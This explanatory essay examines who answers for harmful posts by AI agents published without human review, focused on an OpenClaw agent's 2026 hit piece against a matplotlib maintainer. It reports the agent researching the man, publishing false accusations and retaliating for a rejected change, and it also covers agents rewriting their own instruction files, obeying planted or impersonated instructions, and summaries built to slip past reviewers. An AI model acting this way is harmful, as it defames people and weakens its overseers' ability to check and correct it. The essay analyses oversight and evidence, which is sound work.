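# Accountability for what an AI agent publishes when no human reviewed it

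## The steps from a published statement to a party who answers for it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line without a new instruction for each step, so it can research a person, write about them and publish the result before any human has read it. If the text is false and does damage, the person it describes will want a correction, an explanation or money, and will need someone to ask for it. In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer, and its operator later said they had not read the post before it was published.

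The usual proposals for such cases are human approval before publication, a log of the agent's actions, and an audit trail that an outsider can check. Each supplies a different kind of evidence, and evidence can be missing at several points in tracing a harmful statement to a party who must answer for it.

### How an agent comes to publish

There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents commonly plan, decide and act over several steps with some independence. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test to choose the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Among other things, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own, and to change things on a computer as well as read them.

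OpenClaw, an open-source agent program first released in November 2025, is a useful example because its parts are easy to inspect. The operator installs it on a computer and connects it to a model. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) explains that the model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A few text files hold the agent's name, personality, limits and working rules, and the software includes them in the model's input at every turn. The operator also gives the agent accounts, such as an email address, a login for a code-sharing site and perhaps a blog. When the model returns a request to publish text through one of these accounts, the software carries it out.

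A run can start without a message from the operator. OpenClaw long had a "heartbeat", a timer that had the agent work through a checklist every 30 minutes. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page, ordinary scheduled jobs have replaced the heartbeat, though standard setup still schedules a check every 30 minutes.

*Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the agents' social network Moltbook, describes what such a timer can do. The operator installs a "skill", a text file of instructions for one kind of task. The file includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's recurring checklist. Every half hour from then on, the agent downloads further instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, reading the feed and sometimes commenting or posting. A human verifies the new account by email and a post on X, but no later step requires a human. So the operator's last deliberate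 act may come weeks before the harmful post, and some of the instructions behind the post may come from a server that the operator does not control.

Agents do not always post on their own initiative. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, and humans set off most of what the agents did. Scheduled runs often failed to start, and the agents tended to ask for detailed directions even when their operators had told them to act alone. Software faults explain part of this, and the study used the models of February 2026. Still, somebody has to check whether an agent acted by itself in a particular run.

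### The parties

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent up, gives it instructions and accounts, and keeps it running. Shapira and colleagues use the word "owner", and the nearest term in the EU's AI Act is "deployer". The model provider makes the underlying model or serves it to the operator. The maker of the agent software writes the program around the model, including its default settings and timer. The model provider and the software maker are often different organisations. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The host is the website or platform where the text appears.

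The person harmed may have no dealings with any of the other parties and may see only a web page. That page may give no sign that an AI wrote it, since most of the agents in the index do not tell third parties by default that they are AI.

Sometimes an outsider prompts the agent to publish. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher posed as an agent's owner, described an invented emergency about a named man and told the agent to spread the word. Without any request from its real owner, the agent emailed its whole contact list and tried to post on Moltbook, failing only because of an unrelated suspension.

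### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

People ask who is responsible as if one finding would settle it. There are at least four things to find out:

1. Which system produced the text?
2. Which person or organisation ran that system?
3. What did that person know or choose?
4. Who must pay for the statement, correct it or take it down under the law?

The host's record of how the post arrived and the model provider's record of what its model generated are more useful for identifying the system than marks in the text. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that watermarks and similar signals can help trace AI-generated content, but that fairly simple manipulation can remove or forge them. Even an intact watermark would normally identify only the model, which a great many agents share.

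Investigators can find the operator through sign-up details, payment records and the machine's address, but these may not show the operator's state of mind. For evidence of that, they need the agent's instructions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, identifies the files that hold an agent's persona, limits, recurring tasks and skills. These files show what the agent's configuration allowed it to do unprompted. However, OpenClaw agents can edit them, including their own operating instructions, so an incriminating line is not enough to prove that the operator wrote it.

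The legal question differs from the factual ones because its answer also depends on which duties the law places on which party.

Suppose a neighbourhood blog carries a post falsely saying that the treasurer of a school fund has stolen from it. The blogging platform's records show that the post arrived through an automated connection, and the model provider finds the matching request, so she learns which agent produced the text. The agent's account leads to a throwaway email address, so she does not know who ran it. A retired neighbour then boasts that the agent is his. He says he asked only for summaries of council minutes, and he has wiped the computer, so she cannot tell whether he told the agent to target her. Later, a backup turns up containing his instruction to find out who is stealing and name them. She now knows what he chose, but not whether a court would make him pay or order the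 platform to remove the post.

The answers don't have to come in that order. An operator who comes forward establishes who ran the agent before anyone has opened a log, but the operator's instructions to the agent may remain entirely in doubt.

### Attribution, auditability and accountability

People tend to confuse attribution, auditability and accountability. Attribution means establishing which system produced a statement and which person or organisation stood behind that system. It covers only the first two questions on the list. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy records for an outsider to reconstruct what happened. Accountability exists among people when an identified party has to explain a harm and bear its consequences.

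Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define accountability more narrowly, as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility for violations. They claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they set out formal conditions for an audit. The claim is nearly true by their definition, but it looks too strong in the ordinary sense of accountability, because an operator who signs every post and accepts liability for it is accountable even without logs. An agent with flawless records may also leave no one to answer for its posts if its operator is anonymous, bankrupt or out of any court's reach. It also matters what an audit identifies, because Nian and colleagues trace responsibility from user to agent to skill to tool to service, and most of these are software, which cannot apologise or pay damages.

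### What "no human reviewed it" can mean

The sentence "no human reviewed it" covers at least four situations, and they reflect very differently on the operator.

Sometimes nobody could have reviewed the text, because the agent produced more than its operator could read or worked faster than a person could follow. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". This is a weak excuse for not reviewing a single article about a named person, because an article can usually wait until somebody has time to read it.

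More often, somebody could have reviewed the text but did not. Approval steps are common in agent systems, and IMDA lists external communications on behalf of an organisation among the actions that an OpenClaw agent should not take without approval. An operator who leaves the step out or switches it off has either decided against review or neglected to decide.

In other cases, a person glanced at a draft, or just its first lines, and clicked "approve". The record will then show a review, but it is debatable whether the person meaningfully reviewed the draft. IMDA's framework warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a system because it has usually been right.

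Finally, someone may have approved a category of posts in advance. OpenClaw's default instructions show how easily this happens. In one version of them, OpenClaw tells the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts. Another version, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, allows the agent to do freely anything the user has asked for, posts on the user's behalf included, and to ask first only about public actions that the user did not request. Under this looser wording an operator who types "write a weekly post about how open-source projects treat newcomers" has arguably approved every post in the series, including one that accuses a particular person of something. The operator would probably say that he or she approved no such thing. Both descriptions are fair, and the dispute is over how far the original request reached. (Neither wording is a lock, in any case. Both are text for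 a model to follow, and IMDA cautions that instructions of this sort can be bypassed or "forgotten".)

An operator who says "I never read it" has therefore not yet said which of these things happened.

### The responsibility gap, and a first reply

There is an older argument that in some cases the search for a responsible human must fail, however good the records. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about machines that learn while they operate, and treated moral and legal responsibility together. His argument runs roughly like this:

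1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual passes control from maker to operator. An operator who runs the machine as specified accepts responsibility for what it does, and if the machine departs from its specification, responsibility falls on the maker.
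3. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so neither maker nor operator can predict or control what it does in a given case. Mistakes are part of how it learns.
4. In a growing number of situations no human can supervise the machine, because it has better information, because it is too fast, or because supervision costs too much.
5. Society cannot do without such machines.

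Matthias concludes that there will be some harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible. One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that learns to judge terrain from its own experience and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the argument for present-day agents. It argues that the AI cannot be legally responsible because it is not a legal person, and that the developer cannot predict what it will do. The user who wrote the prompt cannot predict this either, because the agent may make errors, pursue something other than what the user wanted (misalignment), or follow instructions planted by a third party. *The bot that bit back* (2026), a post on the website of HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, applies the same idea to MJ Rathbun.

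The obvious reply is that running an agent without reviewing what it publishes is itself a human act. Anyone who lets a program research and publish about real people can foresee that it will eventually get something wrong about one of them, even if they may not have foreseen the particular statement. The operator exercises the kind of control the first premise requires by deciding, before anything is published, whether to run the agent, which accounts to give it and whether someone must review its drafts.

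The reply mainly weakens the last two premises. Matthias considers human checking in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, and calls it "the trivial solution". He rejects it because the machine is meant for places that have no expert to do the checking, where the alternative may be no diagnosis at all. A blog post can be delayed for review or left unpublished, and society can do without it. Matthias also allows that the maker of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is arguably the main point for agents that publish.

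Some recent work takes a similar view. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, accepts that agents create responsibility gaps but says their independence "veils" human choices, which implies there are choices to uncover. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places ultimate responsibility on the agent's owner. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators look to the deployer, while practitioners answer that deployers struggle to oversee every agent and decision. That difficulty is real, but a company causes it by running more agents than it can watch.

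The reply makes the operator responsible for a risk, which is less than being responsible for a statement. A fair response would treat someone who carelessly deploys an agent differently from someone who writes a lie. The reply is also weaker where the operator barely made a choice. IMDA says that granting OpenClaw broad powers "should be an intentional decision" and not the result of overlooked defaults, which suggests that some people do overlook them.

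Tracing a statement to a responsible party is hardest when the agent has no operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that some autonomous systems may have no human operator, and that there is no technical obstacle to an AI trading stocks from bank accounts it controls. A search for a responsible owner could then fail. Somebody must still have started such an agent, but that person may be untraceable or dead, or may have had no power to stop it for years, so knowing that someone started it does little for an injured person.

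## The MJ Rathbun case and the limits of its evidence

MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. The case is unusually well documented, largely because its target, the engineer Scott Shambaugh, gathered evidence and published four long posts about it, but it is still uncertain whether the agent attacked him on its own.

### What happened

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. He had written up a small speed improvement as a "good first issue", a task the project sets aside for newcomers to learn on. On 10 February 2026, crabby-rathbun (2026), the agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, submitted a change that swapped one array function for a faster equivalent. Shambaugh closed the submission because matplotlib requires each contribution to have a human behind it who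 understands the code.

The attack appeared on 11 February. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts how the agent went through his past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and published some 1,100 words under the title "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post put the rejection down to prejudice and to his fear that an AI could do his work, and accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom". Some of its details were invented, according to Shambaugh. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request, adding: "Judge the code, not the coder." (The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have turned the change down anyway.)

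An apology titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned" followed within days. *Judge the Code*, an online account of the case, reports that the agent admitted it had "crossed a line" and that the original post was gone. Shambaugh writes that the attack post stayed up after the apology, and he is probably right, since he was following the blog closely. The agent kept submitting code to other projects.

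Shambaugh's impression, not based on a count, was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked directly to its blog. This suggests that the post persuaded people who read it without the background. He responded quickly and in public, and *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a Casualty Actuarial Society magazine article from later in the year, describes the resulting "tremendous cost to his privacy".

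According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator appeared in mid-February. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account was inactive by 20 February.

### The operator's account

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. By this account, MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts and none of the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

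Some of the operator's account matches what was already public. Rathbun's GitHub profile on 12 February described a mission of fixing small bugs in scientific code and named no person or company. The operator published the account on the agent's own blog, which shows that they controlled the blog but not that the account is true.

The operator, as quoted by Shambaugh, told the agent to create scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions, finding projects, submitting changes and responding to issues. The agent was also told to blog frequently so that the operator could "just read what it was doing" instead of receiving messages. The operator therefore monitored the agent through its public blog, where anyone could read a post as soon as the operator could, and the arrangement included no review before publication.

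The operator's messages were short, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment or mention, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". In effect, the operator approved replies as a category and told the agent to stop asking about individual ones.

The operator denies ordering the attack or reviewing the post. Between those two denials, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is an admission, but a "not" is almost certainly missing.

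The operator's account also does not rule out that the operator contributed to the attack without ordering it. If the agent reported Shambaugh's rejection before acting on it, the operator's habitual reply would have prompted the agent to deal with him however it chose.

Even the operator's own account is damaging. After linking to its post, the agent reported the negative feedback to the operator, who says they replied only "you should act more professional". So the operator learned of the trouble while the post was still online and could have read it then. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

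### The instruction file

Much of the argument about the agent's behaviour concerns SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. The operator published a copy, which Shambaugh reproduces in full. It begins by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God". Later instructions are to have strong opinions, to "call things out", not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you", and to "Champion Free Speech". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibits being "an asshole" or leaking private material, and treats everything else as "fair game".

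Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with these instructions would write a rant about someone who rejected its code. That is plausible, particularly given the line "Don't stand down", but the file doesn't tell the agent to retaliate, and the attack arguably broke the file's one real rule. Shambaugh also remarks on how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets around its safety training, and this file doesn't contain one.

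An experiment could test the explanation better than a close reading can. Someone could give the same agent the same rejection many times, with and without the combative lines, and count the attacks. But they would need to know which model to use, and *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the model as unidentified.

It is also unclear who wrote the lines. OpenClaw's default file already contains instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns "who you are". Errors such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's, but other lines read like a model's prose. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

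One of the agent's posts contained a second copy of the file, which matched the operator's copy but lacked the last several lines. This is weak confirmation because the operator had access to the blog and could have supplied both copies.

### What the public traces show

Shortly after the attack, Shambaugh asked publicly for an analysis of when the agent had been active. Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet with a method for extracting this from GitHub, and Shambaugh used it to build and publish a fuller data set. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours into that period.

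The 59 hours of steady activity are good evidence that software was doing the work. No single person keeps up a steady rhythm at a keyboard for that long, and the pattern is what one would expect from scheduled jobs. The code change was part of this stretch, so the run began before Shambaugh rejected the change, and nobody can have started it to punish him for doing so.

The timing does not show that the operator was absent. Private messages to the agent do not appear in GitHub's public data, and an instruction to write something angry about the rejection takes only a few seconds to type, so it would leave no gap in the activity. The day after the attack, the programmer Simon Willison discussed this possibility in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026), a short commentary that borrows Shambaugh's title. He thought that an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack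 on its own, but also that it was "trivial" to prompt one to do so while keeping full control.

Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but learned less from it. Much of that activity was in response to other people, so he thought the plot mostly reflected the habits of GitHub users in the United States.

The closest public record to an action log is a second post from 11 February. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026) lists the commands behind the attack. The queries under the comment "Research the target" looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and his history in matplotlib. They turned up the attack post's main charge, that it was hypocritical of him to close the agent's pull request for a 36% speed-up when the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him. The next commands published the attack post and left a comment on GitHub. *Two Hours of War* also lists obstacles, including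 a first comment with a broken link, which the agent had to delete and repost.

GitHub's records could confirm several of these steps. But the post is a boastful story that a model wrote for readers afterwards, not a log made while the agent ran. It goes straight from the closed request to the research on Shambaugh and leaves out the input that set off the research, so readers can't tell from the post whether the operator sent a message at that point.

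### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh used his own judgement to put rough probabilities on three explanations for the attack. He gave 75% to the agent having written it without the operator's instruction, review or approval, 20% to the operator having ordered it, or having seen it happening and approved it, and 5% to a human posing as an AI.

The 5% case is the easiest to assess. Two things support it. Nobody had seen an attack of this type before, and a Tsinghua University study estimated that humans posing as bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook, though Shambaugh notes that some of those humans may only have been prompting their agents. The evidence against it is the 59 hours, the speed at which the agent researched and wrote two posts of around 1,000 words, and the many usual marks of AI text in its writing. The operator's statement, by contrast, rambles and has spelling errors. It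 also uses curly apostrophes, as word processors do, while the agent's posts use straight ones.

This evidence does little to distinguish between the other two explanations. By Shambaugh's figures, an undirected attack is nearly four times as likely as a directed one. Evidence should change that ratio only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other, and an agent ordered to attack would also have worked through the night, written quickly and produced AI-sounding prose.

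The evidence that does bear on the choice is thinner:

- The operator denies giving the order, but has an obvious interest in doing so.
- In GitHub comments, the agent stated that corrective guidance came only after the incident. One of these comments is confused, because in it the agent also claimed to have deployed itself. It mentions guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing", whereas the operator admits only to "you should act more professional". Either the operator said more than that or the agent made some of it up.
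- The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling. But nobody outside knows whether the operator prompted the apology.
- The attack stayed up after the apology, which Shambaugh takes as a sign that no operator was present. By the operator's own account, though, the two were exchanging messages about the reaction.
- There was little reason to expect the post to go viral, so someone looking for attention would have been taking a long shot. This is probably the best of the arguments, although a person who was merely annoyed would not have needed an audience.

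Shambaugh, however, points out that the operator is anonymous, offered only a half-hearted apology, could have messaged the agent at any time during the run, and may have made up the whole account, including SOUL.md. These points show that the operator had the opportunity to direct the agent and is hard to believe, but they don't show that the operator gave an order. A cryptocurrency named after the agent appeared an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News, which could suggest a profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks opportunistic strangers were more likely behind the currency.

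His ordering seems right, but someone who trusts the operator less than he does could reasonably put the two explanations much closer in likelihood. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's blog post *Malicious AI* (2026), which passed on the story, objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. Even seeing the prompt would not be quite enough if the operator were the one who supplied it.

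Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario does not matter, because he considers it bad news whether people now have an easy tool for harassment or agents can attack people unprompted. That is a fair view as far as public safety is concerned, but which scenario occurred still matters a good deal for the operator's responsibility.

The 75% also covers two possibilities, which Shambaugh does not estimate separately. If the operator wrote SOUL.md more or less as published, Shambaugh regards the attack as a predictable result of negligence or apathy. If the agent edited its own file into that state, chance played a larger part, and the operator is at fault more for leaving the agent unwatched. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

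### The missing records

Four facts would have settled most of this, and each has a record that could have established it.

| What is unknown | What would have settled it |
|---|---|
| The operator's name | Sign-up, login or payment records at GitHub, the email service, the server company or a model provider |
| Who wrote which lines of SOUL.md, and when | A dated history of every change, stored where neither the agent nor the operator could rewrite it |
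| What the operator told the agent during the run | The complete message history, with times |
| Which model wrote the attack | The agent software's log of its calls to models, or the provider's record of the response |

The request that produced the attack might have settled most of the second and third questions. OpenClaw sends SOUL.md to the model at every turn, so that request would have contained the file as it stood at that moment, along with any messages from the operator in the same session. If a model provider kept the request and could be made to hand it over, much less would be in dispute. The request would not show who had written each line of the file. An investigator would also first have to work out which of the several providers to ask, and if the operator was running an open model on their own machine at the time, no provider would have a copy.

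The operator's records may no longer exist. According to a notice on the agent's GitHub profile, quoted in Slashdot's 21 February news item *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted*, the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The notice is the only evidence of the deletion, and the operator may have kept a backup or may not have deleted anything. Shambaugh had by then publicly asked for the history of SOUL.md, so if the deletion happened, it destroyed evidence that the operator had reason to know someone wanted.

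### Later developments and similar cases

The AI Incident Database still lists the operator as unknown. None of the six reports it links to on the case concerns a lawsuit, but all six are blog posts or news items, so this is weak evidence about whether anyone has gone to court. The database's editors selected one similar incident, which grew out of the same story. The news site Ars Technica retracted an article about the attack because it contained AI-generated quotations attributed to Shambaugh.

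It is hard to say how often agents have attacked named people since then. On 14 November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on social media for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. His question suggests there was no well-known list nine months after the attack on Shambaugh. He expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common.

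Willison recalls that in December 2025, agents from a project called AI Village wasted prominent open-source developers' time by sending them "acts of kindness". He considers the attack on Shambaugh significantly worse.

A closer parallel comes from Wikipedia, where editors questioned an agent about its edits in early 2026 and the agent then blogged about them by username. *The Interrogation* (clawtom, 2026) is much milder than anything MJ Rathbun published about Shambaugh, and concedes that one editor's hostile question was "not wrong as a question". Another editor had asked whether the agent's operator, Bryan, directed the edits, and the agent answered that Bryan "set a direction and I made the specific choices". MJ Rathbun's operator describes much the same division of labour, and in both cases an outsider would need the operator's messages to know how specific the direction was.

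## Human approval before publication

MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to handle replies itself and not to ask. If the operator had instead required approval for each post, the attack on Shambaugh would have been held until someone reviewed it. The operator could still have approved it, but could not then have easily denied any part in publishing it.

### How an approval step works

A complete approval step runs as follows:

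1. The agent writes a draft and asks to publish it.
2. The software around the agent holds the draft. The software keeps the login for the blog, so the agent has no other way to post.
3. A named person sees the full text, the place where it will appear and the sources for what it says about real people.
4. That person approves, edits or refuses it.
5. The system stores the decision with the person's name, the time and a fingerprint of the exact text, and publishes only a text that matches the fingerprint.

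*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar sequence for any consequential action. The agent pauses, presents structured information to a human, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Some commercial products already work partly like this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so that a person can change the details first. Handing control back suits publishing better because a draft may need only one sentence removed.

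The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. Changing a single comma produces a different string, and nobody can in practice write a second text that produces the same one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action a user approves differs from the one the system carries out. The hash guards against this. For example, if an agent revises its draft while the reviewer is still reading, the system can compute the hash again just before publishing and reject the revised version. Later, an investigator can hash the published post and compare the result with the record. Some websites turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, which would change the hash, so the system should keep the approved text as well. These checks don't help if the operator can rewrite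 the stored record.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the information a reviewer needs may lie outside the action waiting for approval. Suppose an agent posts on Monday that money is missing from a club's accounts, and on Thursday that the treasurer has suddenly resigned. Each post might be approved by itself, but together they suggest that the treasurer stole it. The reviewer therefore needs to see the agent's earlier posts about the same people. They also need the draft itself, not the agent's summary of it, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to get past human reviewers.

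### Fewer harmful posts and a person to name

Human approval can reduce the number of harmful posts and record who allowed the ones that were published, but either can happen without the other. A reviewer who approves everything without checking it prevents no harmful posts, though the record still names them. An automatic filter may block many harmful posts, but there is no reviewer to ask about those it misses.

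The approver's name matters because it helps show what somebody knew or chose, which is the hardest thing to establish in the MJ Rathbun case. A person named on an approval must either defend the text or admit to approving it unread. The person harmed also needs to be able to find the name. They can see a byline on the web page, but not an approval record on an anonymous operator's computer. Even a record they can see doesn't identify the approver if several people share a login called "admin".

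Naming the person who approved a post may also lead to a more careful review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A reviewer who expects to answer for a post has more reason to open its sources.

### Which posts to review

A busy agent can write more finished posts than anyone can read, even if the reviewer skips its searches and tool calls.

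If a company's agent publishes 200 posts a day, reading them all at three minutes each takes ten hours, which is more than one person's working day. If 5% of the posts name a person, reviewing only those ten takes 30 minutes. Spending fifteen minutes on each, enough to open some sources, would take two and a half hours.

| Rule | Daily work in the example | What can go out unread | What the record shows about a harmful post |
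|---|---|---|---|
| Review every post | 10 hours | Nothing, in principle | Who approved that text |
| Review posts that name a person | 30 minutes | Posts that identify someone without a name, and names the filter misses | Who approved it, if the filter caught it |
| Review a random 5% | 30 minutes | 95% of posts, harmful ones included | Usually that nobody read it |
| Delay each post so that a human can stop it | Anything from nothing to 10 hours | Whatever nobody looks at in time | That somebody could have stopped it |
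| Approve a category in advance | A few minutes, once | Everything in the category | Who approved the category |

Reviewing only posts that name a person seems to protect individuals best for the amount of reviewing it requires, and it would have held the attack on Shambaugh for review because his name was in the title. But a post can identify someone without a name, through a description such as "the treasurer of the Elm Street school fund", a photograph or a link. The agent that blogged about Wikipedia editors used their usernames, which a filter for ordinary names might miss. If the company's filter missed one in twenty posts that name someone, one would be published unreviewed every two days on average. The rule also doesn't cover harmful posts that aren't about a particular person, such as bad medical advice.

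Some people already decide what to review based on whom it affects. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the company's coding agent work on all his own code without approvals. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches approvals back on and reads each review.

A company can review a random sample of posts to estimate roughly how often its agent goes wrong, but any particular post has only a one-in-twenty chance of being read. If the agent published one defamatory post a day, the reviewer would take 20 days on average to find one.

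A delay is a small burden, and some evidence suggests that people supervise this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer individual steps than newcomers but interrupt the agent more often. But those users are presumably watching work they care about. If an agent publishes all night, a one-hour delay will expire while its operator sleeps. The operator's silence is also hard to interpret afterwards, because the record is the same whether they read the post and liked it or never opened it.

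Approval by category is sometimes reasonable. In a template policy for newsrooms, Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, lets AI text such as chatbot replies go out without prior review if the tool has clear safeguards and editors monitor it regularly. But people can draw the category too widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write standing rules for commands it may run without asking. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

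### How well people review AI output

Anthropic's figures also show that users approved 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. That alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them, since most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans are written in prose and arrive occasionally, while permission requests are lines of code that arrive by the dozen. A draft article is more like a plan, so people may review drafts more carefully than permission requests, at least when an agent publishes only a few times a week.

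In an experiment that a research vendor also ran for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests in a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is too large for these points to explain fully.

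Users' complaints show the same fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched approvals off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review succeeds.

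*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of how well people check facts against a source. It showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or row. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

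A made-up quotation is probably fairly easy to catch if the original is on the screen, because the reviewer only has to compare two texts. A false inference, such as the claim that Shambaugh rejected code out of prejudice, is likely harder to catch because every fact behind it may be correct.

People are also poor judges of how well they have checked something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not detect, and the instructions warned participants that passing the tests guaranteed little. Participants fixed the mistake in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether feedback or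 practice produced the improvement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the mistake, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Knowledge of the subject helped in that study. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Other results are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. Forming a view first may well have protected them, but a person reviewing a finished draft usually has no prior view to compare it with. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025)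 counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. This suggests that an editor who knows the subject would do better than the averages above.

None of these experiments had an editor review a draft article about a real person. I can only guess, but their results suggest that reviewers would stop an open attack like MJ Rathbun's, which is obvious from its title alone, and miss many plausible false details.

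Several simple changes might help reviewers catch more errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting test items (canaries) among the real ones, and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss them. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who know the subject and do not benefit from the output. Rejecting an item should take no more effort than approving it, since Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they also had to supply the right answer. Those people also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Bonuses may not help. Offering one to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though it was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

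### The reviewer as scapegoat

If reviewers miss most subtle errors, making them answer for those errors may be unfair. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies then make faulty systems look safe. Agencies and their suppliers can adopt a bad algorithm, point to the human who checks it, and leave that human to take the blame.

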